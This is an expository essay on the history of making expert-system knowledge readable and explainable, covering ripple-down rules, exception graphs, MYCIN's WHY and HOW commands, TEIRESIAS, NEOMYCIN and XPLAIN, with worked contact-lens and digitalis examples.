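# Exception Graphs and Ripple-Down Rules: Making Expert-System Knowledge Readable

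## Expert systems and the problem of unreadable rules

An expert system is a computer program that uses an explicit store of expert knowledge to reach conclusions in a specialist field, such as thyroid diagnosis or fault-finding in electrical transformers. Such programs spread between the 1970s and the 1990s, and most held their knowledge as if-then rules. A handful of rules is easy to read, but several hundred are not, and the people who maintained large collections found them hard to explain and change. Ripple-down rules and exception graphs are two related answers to this problem. Starting in 1988, Paul Compton and colleagues developed ripple-down rules, which correct a wrong conclusion by attaching an exception to the rule that produced it. Starting in 1994, Brian Gaines developed exception graphs, which redraw rules and their exceptions so that a person can follow them.

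The difficulty mattered because expert systems had become a commercial product. Gaines recalls in *Knowledge Acquisition* that new companies in the 1980s took the expert systems that universities had built, removed their content and marketed the empty frameworks as "shells". Customers then had to fill the shells with rules, which proved to be the slow part. A specialist called a knowledge engineer sat with an expert and tried to turn what the expert knew into precise statements.

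### The parts of an expert system

Donald Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, divides an expert system into a knowledge base, which stores the rules and concepts, and an inference engine, the general program that applies them. The inference engine stays the same when the rules change. A third part, the dialogue with the user, collects facts about the case and delivers the advice.

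Expert systems usually store knowledge as production rules, which are if-then statements whose conclusions follow when their premises hold. "If the patient's tear production is reduced, do not fit contact lenses" is a production rule with one condition. In each cycle, the inference engine compares the premise of every rule with a running record of what it has established about the case, picks one of the matching rules, and carries out its action. The action may be to give advice, ask the user a question or add an entry to the record. A new entry may allow more rules to match on the next cycle. If the user queries the advice, the program can display the sequence of rules that led to it, as the medical system MYCIN did in the 1970s.

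Michie considered this last ability part of the definition of an expert system. He wrote that a program that decides well but cannot explain itself in terms an expert can relate to might be valuable software, but belonged in another category. According to *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988), developers first assumed that good answers would be enough, then found that clients demanded explanations too.

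### The contact-lens problem

Much of the later work on readable rules uses one small example, which comes from Jadzia Cendrowska (1987), in *PRISM*. An optician must decide whether to fit a patient with hard contact lenses, soft contact lenses or none. Four attributes bear on the decision:

- age: young, pre-presbyopic or presbyopic (presbyopia is the loss of near focus that comes with age);
- spectacle prescription: short-sighted (a "myope") or long-sighted (a "hypermetrope");
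- astigmatism: present or absent;
- tear production: reduced or normal.

One attribute with three values and three with two values make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible patients. Cendrowska's table gives the right decision for each of them: hard lenses for 4, soft for 5 and none for 15. The data has no gaps or errors, which is rare in practice, and she warns that real fitting involves many more kinds of lens and many more factors. The example is useful for showing how a structure works, but it cannot show how the structure performs on a knowledge base of realistic size.

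PRISM, Cendrowska's program for learning rules from cases, produced nine production rules that decide all 24 cases correctly:

1. If the patient is short-sighted and astigmatic and has normal tear production, fit hard lenses.
2. If the patient is young and astigmatic and has normal tear production, fit hard lenses.
3. If the patient is long-sighted and not astigmatic and has normal tear production, fit soft lenses.
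4. If the patient is young and not astigmatic and has normal tear production, fit soft lenses.
5. If the patient is pre-presbyopic and not astigmatic and has normal tear production, fit soft lenses.
6. If tear production is reduced, fit no lenses.
7. If the patient is presbyopic, short-sighted and not astigmatic, fit no lenses.
8. If the patient is pre-presbyopic, long-sighted and astigmatic, fit no lenses.
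9. If the patient is presbyopic, long-sighted and astigmatic, fit no lenses.

The same knowledge also fits into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that starts from a single first test and ends in conclusions, called leaves. Each case follows exactly one path. The lens tree has nine leaves:

- Tear production reduced: no lenses
- Tear production normal:
  - Not astigmatic:
    - Young: soft lenses
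    - Pre-presbyopic: soft lenses
    - Presbyopic:
      - Short-sighted: no lenses
      - Long-sighted: soft lenses
  - Astigmatic:
    - Short-sighted: hard lenses
    - Long-sighted:
      - Young: hard lenses
      - Pre-presbyopic: no lenses
      - Presbyopic: no lenses

Gaines later used this version. Cendrowska's own drawing also has nine leaves but places the prescription before age for patients without astigmatism.

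Tear production comes first because ID3, Ross Quinlan's program for learning decision trees, picks the test that leaves the least uncertainty on average. ID3 measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of cases with each conclusion. The lens data have shares of 4/24, 5/24 and 15/24, so they start at 1.326 bits. Testing tear production reduces this to an average of 0.777 bits, compared with 0.949 for astigmatism and 1.287 for either age or prescription.

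Cendrowska thought this was the wrong thing to optimise. Reduced tear production determines the recommendation, but among patients with normal tear production the uncertainty rises to 1.555 bits. ID3 picks tear production because one of its values is decisive, and then has to test it for every patient. Her example is a presbyopic, long-sighted patient with astigmatism. An optician can turn this patient away in about thirty seconds, and rule 9 gives the same answer without a tear test. A program that follows the tree cannot answer until the patient has paid for a tear test that makes no difference. She adds that in a medical system the unnecessary test might involve surgery.

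The complaint is fair about the programs she had in mind, but perhaps not about trees in general. Gaines replied in *Transforming Rules and Trees into Comprehensible Knowledge Structures* that the trouble lies in how the program uses the tree. For this patient, both branches of the tear test end in "no lenses", so a program that checks both can reach that conclusion without the test.

### Defaults and graphs

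Two further ideas help shrink such structures. The first is a default, a conclusion that stands unless something replaces it. Since 15 of the 24 lens patients should have no lenses, an optician could make "no lenses" the default and write rules only for the other nine. Rules 6 to 9 would then be unnecessary.

The other idea is the directed acyclic graph, a set of points, or nodes, joined by arrows so that no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Branches can rejoin, except in a tree, which is the special case where at most one arrow enters each node. Rules 1 and 2 both require astigmatism and normal tear production, and differ only in the third condition. In a graph, the shared conditions can go in one node, with one arrow to "young" and another to "short-sighted", and both of those can lead to a single node for "hard lenses".

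A tree has to repeat tests that a graph can share. Cendrowska gives an abstract case with four attributes, *a* to *d*, each with three values. Two rules lead to the same conclusion, one when *a* and *b* both have value 1 and the other when *c* and *d* both have value 1. The rules have no attribute in common, but a tree must test the same attribute first in every case. If it begins with *a*, the tests on *c* and *d* must be repeated under several branches, and the two rules become five paths. This repetition is one reason trees for serious problems grow so large.

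### A correct tree that nobody could read

The best-known complaint about unreadable knowledge concerns chess. Michie had brought to Stanford a problem from the endgame of king and rook against king and knight, and Quinlan, who was visiting from Sydney, wrote ID3 to solve it. He then tried the harder problem of recognising positions where the side with the knight is lost within three ply (a ply is one move by one player). Chess masters can take half a minute over such a position and occasionally get it wrong. Quinlan worked out 49 attributes of a position and gave 715 example positions to ID3, which produced a tree of 177 nodes in 34 seconds. The tree was as accurate as Quinlan's best hand-written program, which had taken him months, and it ran five times faster.

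A chess master looked at the tree and could not understand any of it. Michie reported that it was "just a total blackout".

Michie drew a criterion from this, which Quinlan set out and endorsed in a 1991 foreword that Gaines quotes at the start of his paper. To count as an expression of a concept, a description must be correct, a machine must be able to compute with it, and a human must be able to absorb and use it. The chess tree, which Quinlan's own program had produced, met the first two conditions but not the third, so in Quinlan's view it did not qualify as knowledge.

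The story is weak evidence. Michie names no player and describes no test of understanding, and Quinlan's account differs from his in saying that ID3 worked from a complete set of positions rather than 715 examples. But Michie says that his Edinburgh laboratory repeatedly found the same opacity with other chess material, and that industrial associates found it in circuit-board fault-finding and process control. In an Edinburgh thesis, Alen Shapiro also described earlier machine-made rules as opaque to their users, and proposed breaking a problem into parts before learning rules for it.

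Rules learned by a machine can be readable, however. Michie's example is a system from Illinois for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases. A program learned rules from 307 cases, and they were more than 99 per cent accurate on 376 new ones. Barry Jacobsen, the plant pathologist on the project, had supplied his own rules, which were 83 per cent accurate, and after hard work he raised that to 93 per cent. He then adopted the machine's rules as his own reference material, so they had evidently passed Michie's third test, at least for him.

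The third test is harder to apply. Correctness can be counted, but Gaines found no generally accepted measure of how comprehensible a structure is. Smaller structures and those built from familiar concepts tend to be easier to understand, but not always. He also warned against treating an expert's first reaction as final, because the most interesting discoveries are surprising and people take time to absorb them. He doubted that every program that performs well must contain a readable account of its subject.

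Michie and Gaines had different reasons for insisting on readability even when a program works. Michie was concerned about safety. He could tolerate a black box in some applications, but not in the control software of a nuclear power station or in a missile-warning system. Gaines wanted people to learn from what the program had found.

### Why separate rules still interact

Handwritten rules do not necessarily escape these problems, even though a person wrote each one and each makes sense alone. Early advocates emphasized that rules could be understood separately. A typical textbook statement, Poplog's *Production Systems Are Modular*, describes rules as independent, self-contained chunks of knowledge, so that an author can alter or replace one without modifying the others. The program will still run after such a change, but it may no longer give the right answers.

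The lens rules show why. Suppose the optician meets a presbyopic, short-sighted, astigmatic patient with normal tear production. Rule 1 recommends hard lenses. She decides that this is wrong and adds a tenth rule: if the patient is presbyopic, fit no lenses. Both rules now match the patient, and the advice depends on how the inference engine chooses between them. If it applies rule 1, her correction has no effect. If it applies rule 10, this patient gets the right advice, but the program also stops recommending lenses for every other presbyopic patient, including the long-sighted ones without astigmatism for whom rule 3 had correctly recommended soft lenses. The optician could not tell from the wording of rule 10 that it would override rule 3.

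Rules also affect one another in chains. Suppose she adds a rule that a patient who takes antihistamines has reduced tear production. The rule doesn't mention lenses, but its conclusion is added to the case record and satisfies rule 6, so every patient on antihistamines now gets no lenses.

To make a change safely, then, the author has to consider every other rule that could match the same cases and every rule whose premise could use the new conclusion. This takes a few minutes with nine rules but becomes a serious obstacle with hundreds. Gaines and Compton's *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* points out that although the rules are modular, the effects of changing one are not confined to that rule. A small edit can have major effects, and adding knowledge gets harder as the system grows.

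Compton, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, approached the problem as one of maintenance. He had worked on the Garvan thyroid system, a diagnostic program in routine use whose rules had become difficult to maintain. He and a colleague, R. Jansen, looked for a way to arrange rules so that a correction could change only a small, known set of conclusions, and an expert could keep adding knowledge without reviewing all the existing rules.

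Gaines worked at the University of Calgary and had founded the Knowledge Acquisition Workshops, the field's main meetings, with John Boose of Boeing in 1986. He started with knowledge bases that already performed well, whether written by people or learned by programs, because he thought both kinds became incomprehensible when they grew large. He asked whether such a knowledge base could be turned into one that gives the same answers and that a person can understand, and how much of that work a program could do.

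## Explaining a conclusion by showing the rules used

The most direct way to explain a conclusion is to show the rules that produced it. For years, almost every expert system that could explain its conclusions did so by displaying parts of a rule trace, a record of the rules the program used on a case. The method comes from MYCIN, a program that Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections. MYCIN identified the organisms probably responsible and recommended drugs to treat them.

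Explanation in MYCIN began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, its main designer, had added a command called RULE, which printed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own retrospective, recalls that the group then noticed that the rule, translated into English, could partly explain to a physician why MYCIN was asking a question. By 1973 this translation was the only explanation MYCIN could print. That year Gorry, who had worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, argued that experts would need to see each step of a deduction, and the facts behind it, so that they could correct them. The Stanford group agreed and saw that RULE fell well short of this. Randall Davis, who had since joined the project, replaced it with two commands, WHY and HOW.

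### Backward chaining

The commands make sense only if the reader knows how MYCIN searched for an answer. The inference engine described earlier starts from the facts and looks for rules whose premises match them, but MYCIN used backward chaining, which starts from the question and works back towards the facts.

For example, suppose the optician's program holds the nine lens rules and the extra rule that a patient who takes antihistamines has reduced tear production. The goal is to decide which lenses to fit. The program picks a rule that could settle this, such as rule 6, which recommends no lenses if tear production is reduced. It has no value for tear production, so finding one becomes a subgoal. The antihistamine rule could supply the value, but no rule can establish whether the patient takes antihistamines, so the program asks the optician. If she says yes, the program concludes that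 tear production is reduced and then, by rule 6, recommends no lenses.

MYCIN did the same with many more rules, but it tried every relevant rule, even after one had succeeded, and weighed the evidence for and against each conclusion. A consultation involved 20 to 70 questions, according to *Additional Knowledge Structures*, so a physician had good reason to wonder why the program asked a particular one. There was nearly always a reason, because with backward chaining the program asked only when some rule needed the information.

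MYCIN's rules also carried a number. Rule 9 reads, in translation: if the organism is gram-negative and its shape is coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that it is *Neisseria*. (The Gram stain is a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups, and a coccus is a round bacterium.) The .8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the experts would believe the conclusion if the premise were definitely true. The rules were fairly easy to translate into English because they used only 60 building blocks, each with its own template of words and blanks.

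### Why goes up, how goes down

During a consultation, MYCIN built what its designers called a history tree. Each node was a goal and recorded the question or rules MYCIN had used to pursue it, whether each rule had succeeded, and why any had failed. If a rule needed another fact, MYCIN added a goal below the current one to find that fact. WHY moved up the tree from a question to the goal it served, and HOW moved down from a conclusion to its support.

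Scott, Clancey and colleagues print a sample MYCIN session in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program first spells out its interpretation of the physician's question, then replies that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). Under rule 37, if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria.

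The physician types WHY again, and the program moves up one level, explaining that it needs the category to identify the organism using rule 3. She then goes the other way and asks HOW it knows that the organism is facultative. The program cites rule 27, which gave .8 for that conclusion. When she asks HOW it knows that the organism is gram-negative, it replies that she said so in answer to question 11.

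Because the tree also recorded failures, MYCIN could explain why it had *not* reached a conclusion. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it reported that only rule 33 could have led to that conclusion, and that the rule required a round organism, while this one was known to be a rod. It could also report that it had skipped a rule to avoid circular reasoning, and list the steps of the circle. Physicians typed these questions in ordinary English. The language processing was crude, with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns, but it worked because the vocabulary of infectious disease is narrow.

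### What TEIRESIAS added

WHY and HOW were part of TEIRESIAS, a program Davis wrote for his doctoral thesis. It worked alongside MYCIN and was meant to let a medical expert inspect and correct the rules without going through a programmer.

Davis sets out the design in *Explanation* (1980), a chapter of his account of the program. He counted each use of a rule as a single step. He then altered MYCIN to record every step, used the tree of goals to make the record intelligible, and wrote a program to interpret it for the user. Davis openly assumes that a recap of what a program did can serve as an explanation if the level of detail is right. He thought this reasonable for MYCIN, whose rules came from physicians trying to set down their own knowledge, though he had not tested it formally. He did not expect it to hold for every program. For instance, replaying the arithmetic in an electrical-network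 calculation would teach the reader very little physics.

He ranked accuracy above comprehensibility, and both above convenience. He wrote of the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive or hard to put into lay terms, but resisted it because an expert cannot find a fault in a program from a flattering account of it.

The user could add a number to WHY to vary the level of detail. The program measured the length of each step as −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A rule that was certain (CF = 1) had length zero, on the theory that it was probably just a definition, and less certain rules had greater lengths. The program scaled the whole distance to the top goal to 10, so "WHY 4" covered about two-fifths of it in one answer. In Davis's example, this took the physician past three rules at once, from whether the organism appeared in significant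 numbers to which organisms the treatment should cover. Davis admitted that the formula had no formal justification, since certainty factors are not probabilities, but defended it as a way to adjust the amount of detail.

TEIRESIAS also had descriptions of MYCIN's rules. Davis and Buchanan, in *Meta-Level Knowledge*, call this knowledge about knowledge. One form was the rule model, a summary the program generated by reading all the rules with a given conclusion and noting what most of them had in common. The model for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium common in hospital infections, records that such rules generally mention the site of the culture, the Gram stain or the organism's shape, and that the last two tend to appear together. A physician who asked how MYCIN recognised *Pseudomonas* got this pattern first, then the individual rule numbers.

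TEIRESIAS used rule models mainly to help repair the knowledge base, a process Davis covers in *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980). An expert runs a case and disagrees with the result. He uses the explanation commands to trace the reasoning to a faulty or missing rule. He types a correction in English, and TEIRESIAS translates it into the rule language and shows him its interpretation. It then compares the new rule with the rule model. If he has written a *Pseudomonas* rule that mentions the Gram stain but not the shape, the program can report that most such rules mention both. The expert decides whether to add the shape, since he may have left it out deliberately. Finally, the program runs the case again.

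This made faults much easier to find. But a successful rerun shows only that the correction works for the case that prompted it. The optician's tenth rule could pass this test even though it overrode correct advice for other patients.

### The limits Davis listed

Davis acknowledged that the method could explain only what happened through rules and goals. The most serious gap was in the choice of drugs. MYCIN looked for a combination that covered the likely organisms with few drugs and few side effects, and it did much of this in LISP code that the explanation program could not read. The opening questions of a consultation were another gap, since MYCIN asked them routinely and not because a rule required the answers. Davis wrote special replies for some of these cases.

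WHY also had only one meaning. A physician might want to know why MYCIN had asked about one thing instead of another, or why it was asking now. Davis considered these questions valid, but his framework could not answer them. This was partly because some rule authors had ordered the clauses in a premise so that MYCIN would pursue certain facts first, and the system did not record which rules they had written this way.

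MYCIN also could not explain the medical reasons behind its rules. Under Rule 50, if a gram-negative, facultative rod infected a patient in hospital, there is weak evidence (.2) that it is *Pseudomonas*. A student might ask why. The answer is that certain bacteria are very common in hospitals, but MYCIN had no representation of this fact. Davis conceded that such questions can go on forever (why are they common in hospitals?) and that a program has to stop somewhere, but he complained that MYCIN could not answer even the first one.

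TEIRESIAS had no model of the user, so it treated two rules with the same certainty factor as equally informative, even if the physician had known one for twenty years and had never heard of the other. Davis also suggested that an explanation might not have to follow the program's steps. People who have solved a hard problem often see it differently afterwards, and can give a much shorter account than a replay of what they did.

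### Whether physicians wanted explanations

MYCIN's designers had assumed that physicians would want explanations. The evidence came later, in a survey first published in 1981. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* reports the answers of 146 physicians to a questionnaire about computer consultation systems. Eighty-five had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing and filled in the form beforehand. The other 61 were the 41 per cent who responded from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians.

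One part of the questionnaire listed 15 things that a consultation system should do or be. Respondents marked each on a five-point scale from strong disagreement (−2) to strong agreement (+2). Explanation came first:

| A consultation system should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
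| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
| learn new information from medical experts | 0.84 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

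The table leaves out five items from the middle of the ranking. These physicians insisted on explanation, the top item, but not on a program that never got a diagnosis wrong, the bottom item. The 29 non-physicians who returned the form also put explanation first, at 1.78. The tutorial raised physicians' average demand from 0.44 to 0.72 and left the order of the items unchanged, though only half of the participants completed the second questionnaire.

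I would not lean on the survey for much more than that ranking.

The sample was local, and many of the respondents were already interested in medical computing. Teach and Shortliffe say in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the nation's physicians, but in their recommendations they see no reason to expect a markedly different result nationwide. They also conclude that physicians will reject a system that gives dogmatic advice, however accurate it is. The questionnaire recorded opinions about systems that most respondents had probably never used, so it could not show what they would accept in practice or whether explanations would improve their decisions.

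### Faithful, justifying and useful explanations

The survey item also doesn't show what kind of explanation the physicians had in mind. An explanation can have at least three separate merits. It is faithful if it correctly reports how the program reached its conclusion. It is justifying if it gives good reason to believe the conclusion, or a rule behind it, is correct. It is useful if it gives a particular person what they need for their task.

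A rule trace is generally faithful to the program's reasoning. In the part of MYCIN that ran on rules, the trace reported which rules the program had used and which had failed. But a faithful trace can include a false rule. If someone mistypes lens rule 6 so that it recommends hard lenses when tear production is reduced, the trace will report the bad rule accurately. An expert needs that information to find the mistake, but it gives a patient no reason to accept the lenses.

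Conversely, a program might reach its advice through a statistical formula and then print a sound paragraph from a medical textbook to support it. The paragraph could justify the advice without showing how the program reached it. If the formula later went wrong, the paragraph would not help anyone find out why.

Davis had some grounds for thinking that MYCIN's traces could justify its reasoning as well as report it, since the rules came from experts. A specialist who reads rule 50 already knows that *Pseudomonas* is common in hospitals and can supply the missing reason. A student can't, and the project's retrospective accordingly found the lack of underlying reasons most damaging in teaching. The omission was partly deliberate. *Additional Knowledge Structures* explains that the authors often let a rule jump from A to E without mentioning B, C and D, because the intermediate steps would not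 have improved the treatment advice. William Clancey later analyzed these missing reasons, along with the missing reasons for the order in which the program pursued its goals.

How useful a trace is depends on who reads it. If the optician's program rejects contact lenses for a patient who takes antihistamines, the trace shows that it inferred reduced tear production from the antihistamines and ruled out lenses for that reason. A trainee may want to know why dry eyes are a problem for lens wearers. An experienced optician may only want to check that the program has the right patient's details. The patient may want to know whether stopping the tablets would change the answer. The trace is faithful to the program's reasoning in all three cases, but it is most useful to the experienced optician.

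MYCIN could not make such distinctions. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that a simple question could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before, and that MYCIN treated each question as if it were the first. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype to address part of this problem. Its rules represented causes. Each rule had a rating for complexity, and each concept had ratings for complexity and importance. The prototype used these ratings and the user's level of expertise to choose which links in a causal chain to show. A record of the program's steps contains neither the ratings nor the user's level of expertise.

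## Explaining the reasons behind the rules

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the edited form of an article he published in 1983, Clancey reports that MYCIN's rules were poor teaching material. He had been building GUIDON, a program that used the rules to tutor medical students. He expected that students would understand rules that came from experts, and that MYCIN's explanations could provide much of the teaching. He was surprised by how little the explanations helped students, and he went back to the rules to find out what was missing.

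### The tetracycline rule

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay about the rule in 1975, a few months after he joined the project. He knew what every word in the rule meant, but he couldn't see why it was correct.

MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule contains only the child's age and the decision about the drug, not the reason connecting them. A physician can usually ignore the reason because it is the same for every child. But in the unusual case where an infection might kill the child and tetracycline would treat it, stained teeth are the lesser harm, and a physician who knows the reason can deliberately break the rule.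 MYCIN had no information about the teeth, so it could not weigh the staining against the infection.

An explanation that fills in the intermediate steps has to stop somewhere, because a full account of how the drug gets into bone soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggested that people are satisfied when an explanation reaches an idea they already have. Most people accept "it stains the teeth" because they recognise that as harm.

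So a more general statement may explain a rule better than a more detailed one. Another MYCIN rule links a low white-cell count to infection by *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* or *Klebsiella*. Clancey explains that a low count weakens the body's defences, so bacteria that normally live in the body, as these three do, can cause an infection. MYCIN couldn't give this explanation because its rule used the count directly, without the general concept of a white-cell shortage, and its knowledge base didn't even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

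Many rules need much less explanation. For the rule that male patients are not pregnant, it is enough to say that this is a fact about the world. Other rules rest on a definition or on the identifying properties of an organism. Clancey concentrated on causal rules because they depend on a process that they don't state.

### A plan hidden in the order of clauses

The rules also concealed why MYCIN asked its questions in a particular order. Rule 535 has five conditions:

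1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions hold, there is some evidence for two particular bacteria. Their order makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checked them in sequence and stopped when one failed, so putting age before alcoholism kept it from asking whether a small child drank. Whoever wrote the rule had used the order to encode the assumption that small children aren't alcoholics.

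The first and third conditions are part of a larger plan. MYCIN established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that the meningitis was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria. A teacher would tell students to work from the general to the specific in this way. MYCIN followed the plan because the authors had arranged the conditions to produce it, but the program had no statement of the plan to show a student.

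Elsewhere, the order of the rules had no significance. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. In one consultation it asked whether the patient lived in a crowded environment, then about alcohol, then whether the meningitis was acquired in hospital. There was no strategy behind this sequence, though a student might look for one.

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into strategy, structure and support. Strategy is the plan for choosing what to pursue next. Structure is the set of classifications the plan relies on, such as whether a disease's causes are common or unusual. Support is the justification for an individual rule, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth.

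### Strategy without disease names

Clancey and Reed Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's knowledge in a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stated strategy in meta-rules, or rules about how to use other rules. Davis had already given MYCIN some meta-rules, but they mixed strategy with medicine. For pelvic abscesses, one favoured trying rules that mentioned Enterobacteriaceae before those that mentioned gram-positive rods. The principle behind it is to consider common causes first, but the meta-rule doesn't state this, and each new disease would need its own version.

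NEOMYCIN's meta-rules name no diseases. One directs the program to pursue any unusual causes of its current hypothesis. It follows a similar meta-rule for common causes. The medical facts are in a separate classification of diseases. If the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the label "unusual causes", finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and listeria, and investigates each in turn. The same meta-rule works for any disease whose causes carry these labels, and the program can show it to a student as a general principle.

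Some of NEOMYCIN's strategy was still implicit. For example, its meta-rules favoured alternatives at the same level of the classification over more specific diagnoses only because of the order in which Clancey had put the meta-rules. Support, meaning the justifications for the rules, was a bigger gap. When Clancey applied his three categories to a range of expert systems, he found that none of them stored it.

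Clancey later regretted calling the strategy "domain-independent" and preferred "domain-general". By then he regarded a knowledge base as a model made by its builders, and he saw a drawback in making everything explicit. A designer can tell a program to ask general questions before specific ones. If she also specifies when to do so, such as when time is short and the specific finding is rare, the program has to establish those facts before it can follow the instruction, and it may fail to follow it when doing so would have helped.

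### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) took a different approach to the missing support. Whoever writes an expert system has to work out why each step is reasonable, but the program runs without those reasons, so they are normally lost. Swartout compared this to baking from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. His solution was to have a computer write the expert system and record how it did so.

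Swartout tried this on a program from MIT that advised physicians on digitalis, a group of heart drugs. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the toxic dose is not much higher than the useful one, and some patients are unusually sensitive. In 1979, he asked medical students and fellows to use the existing program and say their questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, and some found the program's questions confusing. Others wanted a justification, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose.

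The old adviser could describe its steps but not justify them. In one case it reported that it had added a thyroid condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was bookkeeping, and the physician had to guess that the program was going to lower the dose. The program gave no medical reason for doing so.

XPLAIN starts with two separate stores of knowledge. One, the domain model, contains facts about causes but not about what a physician should do. For example, too much digitalis increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm. Low potassium and high calcium in the blood also increase automaticity.

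The domain principles supply the methods. One covers how to anticipate a drug's toxic effects, and has three parts:

- a goal: anticipate the toxicity of a drug;
- a pattern to look for in the model: a finding that causes the same dangerous change as too much of the drug;
- a method: if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose; otherwise, maintain it.

The principle doesn't mention digitalis or potassium, so with a different domain model it could serve for other drugs.

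XPLAIN's program writer begins with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals, including "anticipate toxicity". It finds the principle for that goal and searches the model for the principle's pattern. Low potassium and high calcium both fit, so the writer fills in the method once for each, producing one instruction to reduce the dose if potassium is low and another to reduce it if calcium is high.

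The writer then has to determine what the adviser should do for a patient with both findings. It checks the model to confirm that neither finding causes the other, because if one did, the adviser would reduce the dose twice for a single problem. It also checks that the two effects are additive. Both conditions hold, so it has the adviser apply the reductions one after the other. Each reduction must multiply the dose by a number below one, because repeated subtraction could make the dose negative. In Swartout's example, a patient's calcium level is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the adviser multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. If the patient's potassium were also low, the adviser would reduce the dose again.

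The writer keeps breaking down goals until only basic operations such as multiplication are left. These operations form the working adviser, and the tree of goals above them records why each one is there. When the adviser asks for the potassium level and the physician types "why?", XPLAIN finds the current step in the tree, looks up the goal it serves and retrieves the causal facts that matched the pattern. It replies that the adviser is anticipating toxicity. It explains that low potassium and excess digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, so the adviser reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the physician then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter reply that points out the similarity to potassium. XPLAIN can also leave bookkeeping steps out of explanations for physicians but show them to the people who maintain the program.

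Writing down the reasons exposed a medical mistake. The old adviser treated myxedema, a disease of low thyroid function, as increasing sensitivity to digitalis, but its effect did not combine with those of the other factors in the way the principle required. Swartout's team went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so it belonged in the calculation of how fast the drug leaves the body.

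XPLAIN could justify reducing the dose, but it could explain less about the size of the reduction because the developer had to supply numerical weights by hand. It also could not explain its check that the effects of different findings are additive, which Swartout acknowledged was a medical matter that physicians might ask about. He had rebuilt major portions of the adviser, but not the routines for judging whether the drug was helping or the model of how the body excretes it. His examples are much clearer than the old program's output, but he does not report testing them with physicians.

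### Explanations that allow a second question

The Explainable Expert Systems project at the University of Southern California took up the same idea and applied it to maintenance as well. *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, by Neches, Swartout and Moore, traces both poor explanations and difficult maintenance to the failure to record the knowledge and reasoning behind a system's design. The project's main prototype, the Program Enhancement Advisor, suggested ways to improve the style of Lisp programs. Swartout, Paris and Moore describe it in *Explanations in knowledge systems*.

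The project made the program writer more flexible than XPLAIN's, which needed a principle that matched the goal. The new writer could restate a goal when it had no method for it. *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris's final report on the project, gives the example of a goal to apply changes that make a program easier to maintain. The writer has no method for this, so it splits the changes into two types that together cover all of them. It then uses a definition in the domain model to restate the goal as replacing a construct with a more general one, which leads it to specific replacements. The system records each restatement so it can explain how a piece of advice follows from a general principle.

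One piece of advice is to replace the Lisp command `setq` with `setf`. Both store a value, but `setf` can store it in more kinds of places. The system can show the user that this generality is the reason for the advice. Paris concedes that some programmers will disagree that using `setf` makes a program easier to maintain, but they can at least see which claim they are rejecting.

The other change was to let users ask about the explanation itself. The system kept a record of what it had told the user and what each part was meant to achieve. In a sample dialogue, the user asks why she should make the replacement and is told that it improves maintainability. She asks "why?" again. MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal and explained why it was trying to improve maintainability. The new system treats the question as being about its last answer and explains why that replacement improves maintainability.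 When she later responds to a definition with "Huh?", it gives an example instead.

### Explanations that leave the program's reasoning behind

XPLAIN and its successor derive their explanations from the same record that produced the program. In *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992), Wick and Thompson argued for a looser connection between explanation and the program's reasoning. They argued that a trace of problem-solving steps mainly suits the engineers who maintain a system, and that other users may need an account that rearranges the reasoning and adds information the system never used. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem, with its own knowledge of the subject. The explanation program starts from the expert system's conclusion and builds an argument for it, which need not follow the system's own steps.

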